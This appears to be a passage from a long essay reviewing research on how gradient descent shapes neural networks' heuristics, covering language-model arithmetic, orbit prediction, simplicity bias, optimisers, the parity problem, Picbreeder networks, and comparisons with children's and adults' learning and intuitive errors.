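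Even an organised method can be less general than the one we learn at school. The circles that Feucht and colleagues found have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and the circles alone can't distinguish them. When the researchers copied the sum for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model sometimes gave 114 instead of 14.

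Models that write an answer digit by digit start on the left, so they must account for a carry before they reach the column that produces it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look just one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the ones digits, which are two columns away from the hundreds. A model that ignores the ones digits may write 302 instead of 402. With random digits, the next column leaves the carry uncertain in 10 per cent of cases when you add two numbers and in 20 per cent when you add three. This fits the paper's finding that looking one column ahead works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

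Gradient training can also produce a real procedure for carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network that learned multiplication from examples with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the spaces to store the number to carry. The paper suggests that large language models lack such a method because their training data never required them to learn one. If so, they rely on partial rules because of their training data, not because of a limit on what gradient training can produce.

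### Predicting orbits without gravity

Rules that work well on familiar problems may be useless on related ones. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation or only how orbits usually look.

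Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state of the system, and they determine everything that happens next.

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that we can discover what a learner has understood by teaching it something new from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets, each about a different quantity that depends only on the state, and trained a copy of the network on each. A network that had learned to use the state should give similar answers for similar states, whichever quantity it was learning. This one often failed to do so, and it often gave similar answers for states that were very different.

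They then trained the network to predict the force itself, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple learning method the true states instead, the search recovered Newton's law.

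The network had enough information to account for the masses. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, but the researchers had given the network the correct force at two points on each test orbit. Since the masses don't change, the only thing left to predict was how the force varies with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still failed. The strange formulas are good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, though they don't do much to show that it had learned five other laws, because they may come from the search program. If the network's predictions were merely inaccurate, a program searching for a neat formula could fit their errors differently in each sample.

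In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded the data, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than distant ones. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it lacked the distances it needed to calculate forces.

Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which is roughly what the astronomer Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. When they limited the network to the last few positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces. So gradient training can lead to either method. The researchers knew which law they wanted when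 they chose these changes, as Dreyfus would have pointed out, but they didn't build the law into the network.

The orbit study also doesn't show that networks are unlike people in this respect. Kepler could predict orbits very well without knowing about gravitational force, and a network that only has to predict positions doesn't need it either. Newton later looked for an explanation that would also cover other phenomena, but the network's training never rewarded it for doing so.

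### Are these heuristics in the human sense?

The rules inside these models fit the broad definition of a heuristic, since they take little computation and sometimes fail. But a person's heuristic usually replaces a harder calculation. If you estimate 226 − 68 as 230 − 70 = 160, you avoid the exact subtraction. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is more like a step in a calculation than a shortcut around it, because it needs information about both numbers and contributes to an exact answer. The model's approximate path for 36 + 59 is closer to human estimation, and so is looking one column ahead to guess the carry.

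These rules also don't guide a search. The model produces 158 in one pass through its layers, without choosing between approaches or abandoning one. The rules show that gradient training can produce many small, useful tendencies that nobody programmed, but they are weak evidence about whether it can produce a sense of which approaches are promising.

People also mix methods. Videla's *Rune article companion* gives the examples of remembering 7 × 8, using a written method for 963 ÷ 17 and estimating a tip. Claude's two paths resemble things people do. Many of us know the sums of single digits by heart, and someone choosing between 85, 93 and 95 as the answer to 36 + 59 might combine a rough estimate with the last digit. Some people surely also work out six months after August by adding 6 to 8 and subtracting 12. But people mostly do these things one after another, and nobody deliberately adds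 remainders on several circles at once.

Finding small rules in a network is not enough to show that it calculates differently from us. Researchers describe the network neuron by neuron, while we usually describe people's thinking by the steps they are aware of. When someone remembers that 7 × 8 is 56, many brain cells must contribute, and the person doesn't notice what each of them does. If we could trace human arithmetic in the same detail, it might also look like a collection of small rules, though not necessarily the same ones.

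Shared mistakes can also mislead us, because they can have different causes. When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers incorrectly, its answer tends to have mostly the right digits but be far off in size, such as 645 instead of 345. A pupil can make the same kind of mistake by slipping in the hundreds column, but Llama receives each of these numbers as a single symbol, so it can't have slipped in a column as the pupil did.

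Claude's false account of its own method is more familiar, because people in the choice-blindness experiments also gave plausible explanations of things they hadn't done. However, someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can usually describe the steps correctly, because they were aware of each one and can see the carried 1 on the page. Claude answered in a single word and had no such record. When a model writes out its working before it answers, it can use the written digits in later steps, and its description of the method is more likely to be true.

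## Whether gradient descent itself shapes the heuristics

What a network learns depends on its data, design and size as well as on gradient descent. In the orbit experiments, for example, the network learned a different method when Liu and colleagues changed how much of each orbit it received. To find out what gradient descent itself contributes, researchers have to change the training rule while keeping everything else fixed.

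### A preference for simple cues

Trained networks tend to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complex ones, and this simplicity bias can be strong. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures with two halves, a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could sort the pictures perfectly by using either half. After training networks on 50,000 of these pictures, the researchers tested which half the networks relied on by shuffling one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the score to 0.5, no better than guessing. Shuffling the photographs left the score at a perfect 1, which showed that the networks had ignored them completely.

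Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which they defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two classes. In one version, the simplest cue could be right at most 95 per cent of the time, while any of the more complex cues allowed perfect accuracy. The networks still relied on the simplest cue alone. Someone who uses take-the-best also bases each decision on a single cue, but tries the most valid cue first, whereas these networks used the one that was easiest to learn.

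In the pictures, the digit is a shortcut because it works only as long as zeros keep appearing with cars. Language models learn shortcuts too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts how BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether they share the same words. By that rule, "the lawyer paid the doctor" would follow from "the doctor paid the lawyer". *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes image networks that pick up traces of JPEG compression, which people can hardly see. The networks can use this cue because they receive exact pixel values, not because they were trained by gradient descent.

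A shortcut also has to work on the training data. If half of the zeros had appeared with trucks, the digit would have been useless, and the networks would have had to learn something about vehicles. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same pictures and softens the original result. It reports that networks generally do respond to the photographs, if we treat the strongest components of what they have learned as the features that matter.

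### Networks found by guessing

One way to test whether the preference for simple patterns comes from gradient descent is to fit a network without it. Chiang and colleagues repeatedly chose a network's weights at random until the network fit its training examples. Networks found this way also did well on new examples. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the network's design. Most settings of the weights in an ordinary network produce a simple function, so a random network that fits the data is probably a simple one. The result disappeared with a design that lacked this tendency.

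Suppose a million settings of the weights produce a simple rule, and ten produce a complicated rule that fits the same examples. Random guessing will find the simple rule 100,000 times as often, even though the procedure itself doesn't favour simplicity. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like this random sampling, but their argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

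Other researchers found that guessed networks did worse than trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavourable experiments had used very little data, at most 32 training examples. They therefore compared the methods at several sizes of training set. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. Guessing until one fitted hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical fitting network does. These are the results for one design on handwritten digits, where blind guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time:

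| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD with small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

With 600 images, a typical random network comes within seven percentage points of SGD, so most of the ability to generalise must come from the design and the data. With 30 images, gradient descent makes a much larger difference. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from the random batches, since it did at least as well here without them.

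The gap between random networks and SGD shrank in most of the other cases too, but never closed. Pakman and colleagues point out that their small networks with two-valued weights are quite unlike modern ones. Still, the experiments make it hard to attribute simplicity bias to gradient descent alone.

### Changing the optimiser

Engineers rarely train large models with the plain update rule described at the start. They use variants called optimisers, which turn the gradient into a different step. Adam has long been the standard optimiser, and the newer Muon has become popular because networks learn faster with it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) investigates whether this speed affects what a network learns.

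The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, and so does their gradient. We can split the gradient into separate patterns, each with its own strength. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 1, plain gradient descent moves the weights ten times as far along the first as along the second. The Muon optimizer sets all the strengths to about 1, so it moves the weights about equally far along both.

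For simple networks that start with small weights, theory predicts that gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The time it takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern half as strong takes twice as long. A simplified version of the Muon optimizer learns all of them at the same speed.

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a network on handwritten digits to which they had added a single bright pixel whose position depended on the digit. To see which cue the network used, they tested it on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits, such as a 7 with the pixel for a 6. The network relied more on shape when trained with SGD and more on the pixel when trained with Muon. The training data were the same, so the difference came from the optimiser.

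However, when the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD. The pixel had become the stronger pattern, and SGD now learned it first. So which optimiser leads to better heuristics depends on whether the strongest pattern in the data is the one we want the network to learn.

In another experiment, a network had to read the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different codes and answer through seven different output channels. All the codes and channels shared one middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest, so it had evidently memorised each combination separately. A person who could read numbers in seven languages and say them in seven wouldn't need to practise every pair, so here the network trained with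 SGD generalised more like a human.

Other results complicate this picture. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias than SGD and generalises better on several datasets with misleading cues. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that Muon can also learn strong patterns before weak ones when trained with small random batches. But the simplified Muon in the experiment with seven codes also used batches, and it still memorised.

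### Learning rules and children's concepts

Learning strong patterns first may also make networks more like children. Psychologists have found that children usually learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before fine ones. Their understanding sometimes changes in abrupt stages. They also make mistakes they can't have learned from experience, such as believing that worms have bones.

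*Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, NeurIPS 2020) reports which learning rules reproduce these three features. A small network learned 15 properties of eight plants and animals, such as an oak and a canary. The researchers varied the learning rule with two settings. One controlled how strongly the network's output fed back into its middle layer. The other controlled the strength of Hebbian learning, in which connections grow simply because the units at both ends are active together. When both settings are practically zero, the rule is gradient descent.

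Networks trained with many of the rules eventually learned every property, but only some of the rules reproduced the three features of children's learning. Gradient descent and other rules with similar settings reproduced them, but networks with strong Hebbian learning did not.

The reason is much the same as in the experiments with Muon. The difference between plants and animals affects many properties, so it is the strongest pattern in the data, and gradient descent learns it first. For a while, the network can distinguish animals from plants but not one kind of animal from another, so it may assign any animal a property that most animals have. The false belief about worms and the network's reliance on a giveaway pixel could therefore both come from learning strong patterns first.

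The learning rules also led to different guesses about new facts. When a network trained by gradient descent learns that oaks have some new property, it extends the property to everything early in training, mainly to plants later, and mostly to the pine, the only other tree, by the end. With a certain combination of feedback and weak anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens the connections between units that are active together, the network came to treat the oak and the pine as opposites, and its guesses did not follow the family tree even at the end of training.

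The experiment used a tiny network and a very tidy set of facts, and Cao and colleagues say that Hebbian learning might produce the same features with other data. Several learning rules reproduced these features, so we also can't conclude that the brain uses gradient descent. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that gradient descent must lead to an alien way of learning.

### Parity and the need for partial credit

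Gradient descent has a mathematical limitation on some problems. Suppose the input is a random string of *d* zeros and ones, and someone has secretly chosen some of the positions. The label is the parity of those positions, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If the secret positions are 2, 3 and 5, the string 01101 has three ones in those positions, so its label is "odd". The learner sees many labeled strings and has to learn to predict the label of a new one.

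This is hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found positions 2 and 3 but not 5 is right when position 5 holds a zero and wrong when it holds a one, so it is right half the time, the same as guessing.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved what this means for the gradient. At any setting **w** of the weights,

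variance of the gradient across possible secrets ≤ *G*(**w**)² / 2ᵈ

The left side measures how much the gradient depends on which positions are secret. *G*(**w**) is a limit on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights, and 2ᵈ is the number of possible secrets, which is about a billion when *d* is 30. If *G* is 1, the gradient then typically differs by only about 0.00003 from one secret to another. If each example adds random noise of about one unit to the gradient, averaging out enough noise to detect that difference would take roughly a billion examples.

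The bound holds for every network design, so a larger or deeper network doesn't help. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiment, a network did no better than guessing within a reasonable time once *d* reached about 30. But the problem itself isn't especially hard, because each labelled string is an equation about the secret positions, and a computer can solve for them with ordinary algebra from a few dozen strings.

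The theorem doesn't quite prove that SGD must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the secret from the gradients on individual strings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that failure can be proved if the gradients contain tiny errors. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) emphasises that the choice of inputs also matters. For example, if every string contained a single 1, each label would reveal whether the position of that 1 was part of the secret.

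Training on intermediate steps can also remove the obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small pictures, each of a line sloping up or down, and trained it to tell whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned much more slowly as the number of pictures grew, and eventually made no progress even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. Each picture now had its own right answer, so the network could improve at reading one slope without getting all the others right.

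The same idea would help with the secret positions. Suppose the training data showed a running tally after each position, which for 01101 would be even, odd, even, even, odd. The network would then only have to learn whether a one in each position changes the tally, and it would get separate feedback for each position. Worked solutions in textbooks provide this kind of help, unlike a reward that depends only on the final answer.

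This limitation hardly separates networks from people. Sensing that an approach is promising depends on being able to tell that a partial solution is better than none. In the parity problem, a partial solution is no better than none, so a person would have no useful hunches either. A mathematician would solve the problem by noticing that algebra applies, and a network might do the same if it had learned algebra from other problems.

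### Tangled and orderly networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue more directly, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, that SGD leads to poor internal organisation. They compare SGD with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The software then produced slightly altered offspring.

A small network draws each Picbreeder picture. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour. Researchers can therefore draw any neuron's activity as a picture too, and see how the network builds up the image.

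One of the pictures that people bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generates it into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, then trained a network of the same design from random weights with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD-trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer.

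Changing a single weight also affects the two networks differently. In the Picbreeder network, it can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the SGD network it produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation *fractured*, because it handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others.

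They suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly counted nine things in all three trials when told about three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it counted ten in all three when the objects were changed to three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It seemed to lack a general ability to add. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but we can't tell from its answers whether it had one general method or had learned more special cases.

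Kumar and colleagues found disorder in the SGD network when they looked at combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. A serious objection to attributing this disorder to gradient descent is that the two networks came about in very different ways. Picbreeder's visitors weren't trying to make a skull. They found a symmetrical shape first, then something like a face, and later the skull. They probably kept choosing symmetrical images because people like symmetry. The software also started with small networks and gradually added to them. The SGD network was trained to match the finished skull from the first step, and copying one skull didn't particularly require learning that skulls in general are symmetrical.

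The comparison changes the training rule, the goal, the order of learning and the growth of the network at the same time. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that SGD must lead to tangled networks, and they cite an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary method had to reproduce a fixed picture. The resulting networks were much larger than the original ones, which suggests that they were tangled too. The fixed target may therefore matter more than SGD does.

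Later experiments support this caution. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the connections of a Picbreeder network but trained new weights by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of the neurons became symmetrical, though the network was less orderly than the original. They also trained a network with 5,477 weights and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, until 343 weights remained. This also made the network more orderly, whereas standard ways of cutting a network to the same size did not. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

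Two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis have since helped to show that gradient descent can do better. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first. In one version, it has to squeeze each neuron's whole picture, 65,536 pixels, through just two numbers and then rebuild it. The main network trains on

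loss = error on the task + λ × error in rebuilding its activity

where λ sets how much the second part counts. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so the main network has an incentive to use them. When Sheppard and colleagues trained it to draw a butterfly, its neurons respected the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of a network trained in the usual way.

They also tried the method on modular division, which is like division on a clock with 97 hours. A typical network trained with the method learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as a network trained without it. These results suggest that a better loss might be enough to produce orderly networks, although Kumar and colleagues had suggested that such networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Nobody has yet shown that the method helps a large language model.

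### Training as evolution

The Picbreeder example contrasts evolution with gradient descent, but the two may have more in common with each other than either has with human learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares training a network to the evolution of our species, and what a finished model does with the text in front of it to what a person learns in a lifetime.

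Buckman uses this to explain several familiar differences between language models and people. Pretraining takes far more text than anyone could read, and further training on one skill can ruin another. People can learn from a short explanation and seldom lose a skill suddenly. But a finished language model can also pick up a new task from an explanation or a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Evolution, like training, was slow and needed an enormous amount of experience. It also resembles gradient descent mathematically, since under certain assumptions the average change in a trait from one generation to the next follows the gradient of fitness.

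If Buckman is right, we should compare a network's millions of training games with whatever prepared a chess player's brain to learn chess, not with the player's years of practice. Those years are better compared with what a model learns from its prompt. The slowness and waste of training would then be no evidence that a network's heuristics differ from ours.

Buckman himself mentions two weaknesses in the comparison with evolution. Large language models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a newly trained model can do far more than a newborn baby. The second difference probably arises because pretraining uses text by people who had already learned a great deal. Nobody is born knowing the capital of France or a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, but a model's weights can contain both. Pretraining seems to do the work of both evolution and school, so comparing it with evolution alone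 excuses too much.

### Which differences come from gradient descent

We can attribute a difference to gradient descent if it goes away when researchers change only the training rule. The clearest example is the order in which a network learns, which both Muon and strong Hebbian learning change. Plain gradient descent favours strong patterns, which sometimes leads to shortcuts, but also to shared structure and to mistakes like those of children. The need for partial credit is also a limitation of gradients, though people's hunches depend on it too.

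The case that gradient descent itself is responsible is weaker for simplicity bias, because randomly chosen networks also have it. It is also weaker for tangled organisation, because gradient descent produces more orderly networks when researchers change the connections or the loss. Nobody has tested whether gradient descent causes KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, since every version of KataGo learned by gradient descent.

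The version of gradient descent also matters. Engineers train most large language models with Adam or Muon, so a habit that appears only under plain SGD may not exist in the models people use.

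## Learning, insight and error in people and networks

The small network's learning about plants and animals shared some general features with children's learning, but the network and the children had different lessons. Other researchers have given people and networks the same task in the same order to see whether they make the same mistakes as they learn.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to learn to tell good bugs from bad ones. There were eight bugs, which differed in three features: wings, body and antennae, each of which came in two kinds. A rule about one feature sorted six of the bugs correctly, and the other two were exceptions. For example, bugs with round wings might be good and those with double wings bad, with the rule reversed for bugs that have both a striped body and curly antennae. Body or antennae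 alone would sort only four bugs correctly, no better than guessing, so they help only if you consider all three features together.

Each person judged 240 bugs and found out after each guess whether it was right. The researchers also trained one small network per person on the same sequence, adjusting its weights after every bug.

People and networks both learned the rule first. When the exceptions were mixed in evenly from the start, people got 44 per cent of them right in the first fifth of training, which is worse than guessing, because many applied the rule to the exceptions. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44 per cent, after about 70 bugs.

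The order of training mattered too, although every order contained each bug equally often:

| Order of training | People who learned the rule and its exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% |
| Exceptions mixed in evenly | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19% | 29% |

Rubruck and colleagues looked inside the networks to find out why. Early in training, a network represents all eight bugs almost entirely along a single line, from good wings to bad wings. The features it ignores produce little activity and therefore small gradients, so it is slow to learn about them later. A growing share of exceptions helps the network separate them from the other bugs. People's response times are only indirect evidence, but they fit this account. When exceptions were evenly mixed in, people at first took no longer over them than over ordinary bugs.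 From the third block onwards they took about 8 to 11 per cent longer, as if they had begun to treat the exceptions differently.

If this explanation is right, introducing exceptions gradually should help most when a learner has become used to ignoring features. The researchers tested this on 1,027 new people, who first practised on other bugs. After practice with a one-feature rule, the gradual order raised the share who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 42 to 79 per cent. After practice with a rule that combined two features, the increase was only from 51 to 73 per cent. Networks showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when the researchers froze the layer that represents the bugs.

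The second experiment is better evidence that the networks resemble people. In the first, the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy, so some of the resemblance was built in. For the second, they kept those settings and adjusted only how often the networks answered at random.

People and networks also differed in some ways. The gradual order made people better at ordinary bugs as well as exceptions, but it made networks slightly worse at ordinary bugs. An extra block of evenly mixed practice removed this disadvantage, so the most recent examples had apparently influenced the networks too strongly. The networks also received three numbers for each bug, whereas people had to pick the features out of a picture.

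### Children's physics and the stages of training

Infants learn in stages what keeps a block from falling. At three months, they expect it to stay up as long as it touches another block, even from the side. By about five months, they expect it to fall unless something is underneath, and by six and a half months, they consider how much of it is supported. At about twelve and a half months, they also consider its shape.

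Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, reported that a network learned these rules in the same order. They trained it to predict what would happen next in 100,000 short videos of two blocks. As training went on, they showed it pairs of videos, one in which a block behaved normally and one in which it broke a rule, and compared the network's surprise at the two. The difference in surprise grew fastest for the contact rule, then for the position and overlap rules, and slowest for the shape rule.

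A year later, the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2023). They added videos of collisions and of objects passing behind screens, and this time counted how often the impossible video was the more surprising one. The network learned three of the four rules about blocks, but at roughly the same rate. It did second best on shape, which infants learn last. It also learned the rules about hidden objects all at about the same time.

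The change of measure may explain part of the reversal. The first study measured how quickly the difference in surprise grew, which depends on how large that difference eventually becomes. A block that hangs in mid-air may cause larger prediction errors than one that stays up despite its awkward shape, even if the network learned both rules at the same time. The second study avoids this problem by counting the pairs that the network gets right, so I would give it more weight.

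The networks also never made one mistake characteristic of infants, who at about eight months judge that a tall object won't move when something hits it. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues think this is because babies who are starting to move around mostly encounter tall objects that stay put, such as walls and furniture. The networks had no such everyday experience to learn this from. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest training a network on videos recorded from infants' point of view. If it then made the same mistake, the difference between infants and networks would come from experience, not the method of learning.

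### Growing up as optimisation

Some psychologists think that development resembles stochastic optimisation, the family of methods that includes SGD. Giron and Wu (2023), in *Do humans and algorithms learn alike?*, compare such a method to a tennis ball that bounces around a hilly landscape and gradually turns into a bowling ball that only rolls downhill. On this view, children try many different things and then settle into strategies that work.

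Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, tested the idea with 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each person had 25 clicks to find rewards on a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles tended to have similar rewards. The researchers described each person's strategy with three numbers. One measured how far the person generalised from one tile to others, another how random their choices were, and the third, β, how much they valued exploring uncertain tiles:

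value of a tile = expected reward + β × uncertainty

Suppose a familiar tile pays 60 and an unfamiliar one should pay about 50, with an uncertainty of 20. Someone with a β of 0.2 values the unfamiliar tile at 54 and returns to the familiar one, while someone with a β of 1 values it at 70 and tries it.

Children aged five and six seldom clicked the same tile twice and explored so much that their average reward fell during a round. All three numbers changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off at ages between about 8 and 13.

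Giron and colleagues then used several optimisation programs to search for better numbers, starting from those of the youngest children. The most successful program followed a path similar to people's development until around ages 14 to 17. Adults generalised less widely and explored less than the program, but the program didn't earn reliably more. The researchers suggest that people also avoid strategies that take a lot of mental effort.

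This is only weak evidence that people learn by anything like SGD. The program used stochastic hill climbing, which compares possible changes and favours those that earn more, without calculating a gradient. It also adjusted three numbers, not the weights of a network. Many kinds of learning progress fast at first and later level off. The study also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up.

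### Sudden jumps from gradual learning

People sometimes improve suddenly when they notice something they had overlooked. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, found that networks can also improve suddenly, even though SGD changes them in small steps.

One study compared 99 people with 99 networks. The people saw clouds of moving dots and had to learn which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and the dots' colour varied at random. Later, without announcement, the colour also began to indicate the right key. On the hardest trials the movement was so jumbled that people were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so a sudden improvement on these trials suggested that someone had started to use colour.

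Forty-nine people improved more abruptly than anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By the same test, 46 of the networks also improved abruptly. The jump came after an average of 130 trials for people and 175 for networks, and the delay varied widely in both groups. Around the jump, accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 62 to 83 per cent for people and from 66 to 86 per cent for networks.

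The networks were very simple. Each had one input for movement and one for colour, and multiplied each input by a weight and by a "gate", an adjustable number that works like a volume control:

output = (movement gate × movement weight × movement) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour) + noise

The network chose a key according to whether the output was positive or negative. Training reduced this loss:

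loss = ½ × (output − right answer)² + λ × (|movement gate| + |colour gate|)

The second term is a regularisation penalty that discourages large values. It closes a gate unless its input is useful, so the colour gate stays shut while colour is random. Löwe and colleagues also added random noise to each update, which can move the colour weight away from zero. While the gate is shut, this weight has almost no effect on the output, because the network multiplies it by a gate value of practically zero.

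Once colour becomes useful, the error tends to open the gate while the penalty tends to close it. Apart from the learning rate, which multiplies both, the opening push is

error × colour input × colour weight

and the closing push is λ. In the experiment, the colour input was about 0.22 and λ was 0.07. Suppose the output is off by 0.5. The networks that later jumped had an average colour weight of 1.2, which gives an opening push of 0.5 × 0.22 × 1.2 = 0.13, so the gate starts to open. The others had an average weight of 0.4 and a push of only 0.04, so the gate stays shut. An open gate also lets the colour weight grow, and a larger weight opens the gate faster. The two reinforce each other, which makes performance jump even though the learning rate never changes.

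Löwe and colleagues call what the network has stored behind the closed gate "silent knowledge". The term fits the period after colour becomes useful, when the network learns about it for a while before its choices improve. But the network starts that period with a colour weight that arose from noise while colour was still irrelevant, so that initial weight isn't knowledge that colour matters. The networks that jumped were partly lucky. When the researchers gave new networks the average weights of those that had jumped, the share that jumped rose from 46 to 71 per cent. No networks jumped without noise in the updates.

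The close match between 49 people and 46 networks doesn't mean much, because the number of networks that jump depends on λ and on the amount of noise. In larger networks with a hidden layer, only 18 of 99 jumped. The networks also had three times as much initial training as the people. The more interesting result is that one gradual learning rule can produce jumps that are sudden, delayed and limited to some learners. Networks with no penalty, or with one on the squares of the gates, didn't show this combination. They learned to use colour sooner and did better on the task than the networks that resembled people.

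### Whether a jump is an insight

Even in people, sudden improvement and conscious discovery don't always go together. Of the 49 people who improved suddenly, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour and ten did not. Another 18 people said they had used colour, but their improvement wasn't abrupt enough to count as sudden. Löwe and colleagues don't claim that their networks had insights in the full sense, because the networks have no awareness of their own thinking.

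The networks also had less to discover than people do in many insight problems. Colour was one of their two inputs, and they only had to start using it. Someone trying to cover the damaged chessboard with dominoes has to think of counting the squares of each colour, which isn't one of the puzzle's moves. So the experiment explains how a learner might notice a neglected cue, but not how anyone comes up with a new idea.

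If a network with two inputs can improve suddenly while learning gradually, we can't conclude from suddenness alone that human insight depends on a special mental process.

### Intuitive mistakes in language models

Some questions tempt people into a quick, wrong answer. If the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days, when was it half full? The answer is after 59 days, but many people say 30. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave such questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They wrote new versions of the questions so that a model couldn't repeat an answer from its training text.

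The smallest models mostly gave strange or evasive answers, and gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5 per cent of the time. The most capable GPT-3 model gave it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people. A model has to understand the question and be able to halve 60 before it can make the human mistake of answering 30, so a better model can make that mistake more often. The tempting answers fell to 15 per cent with ChatGPT-3.5 and disappeared with ChatGPT-4, which was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for people.

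ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, which helps to avoid the trap. But ChatGPT-4 was still right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to give only a short answer, so it seemed to have good intuitions about these questions. The older GPT-3 model could acquire them too, and its accuracy on doubling problems rose from 12 to 92 per cent after seven solved examples in its prompt. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), suggests that ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar questions. The models may therefore have stopped making the human mistake because they had become familiar with this type of question, not because their judgement had improved in general.

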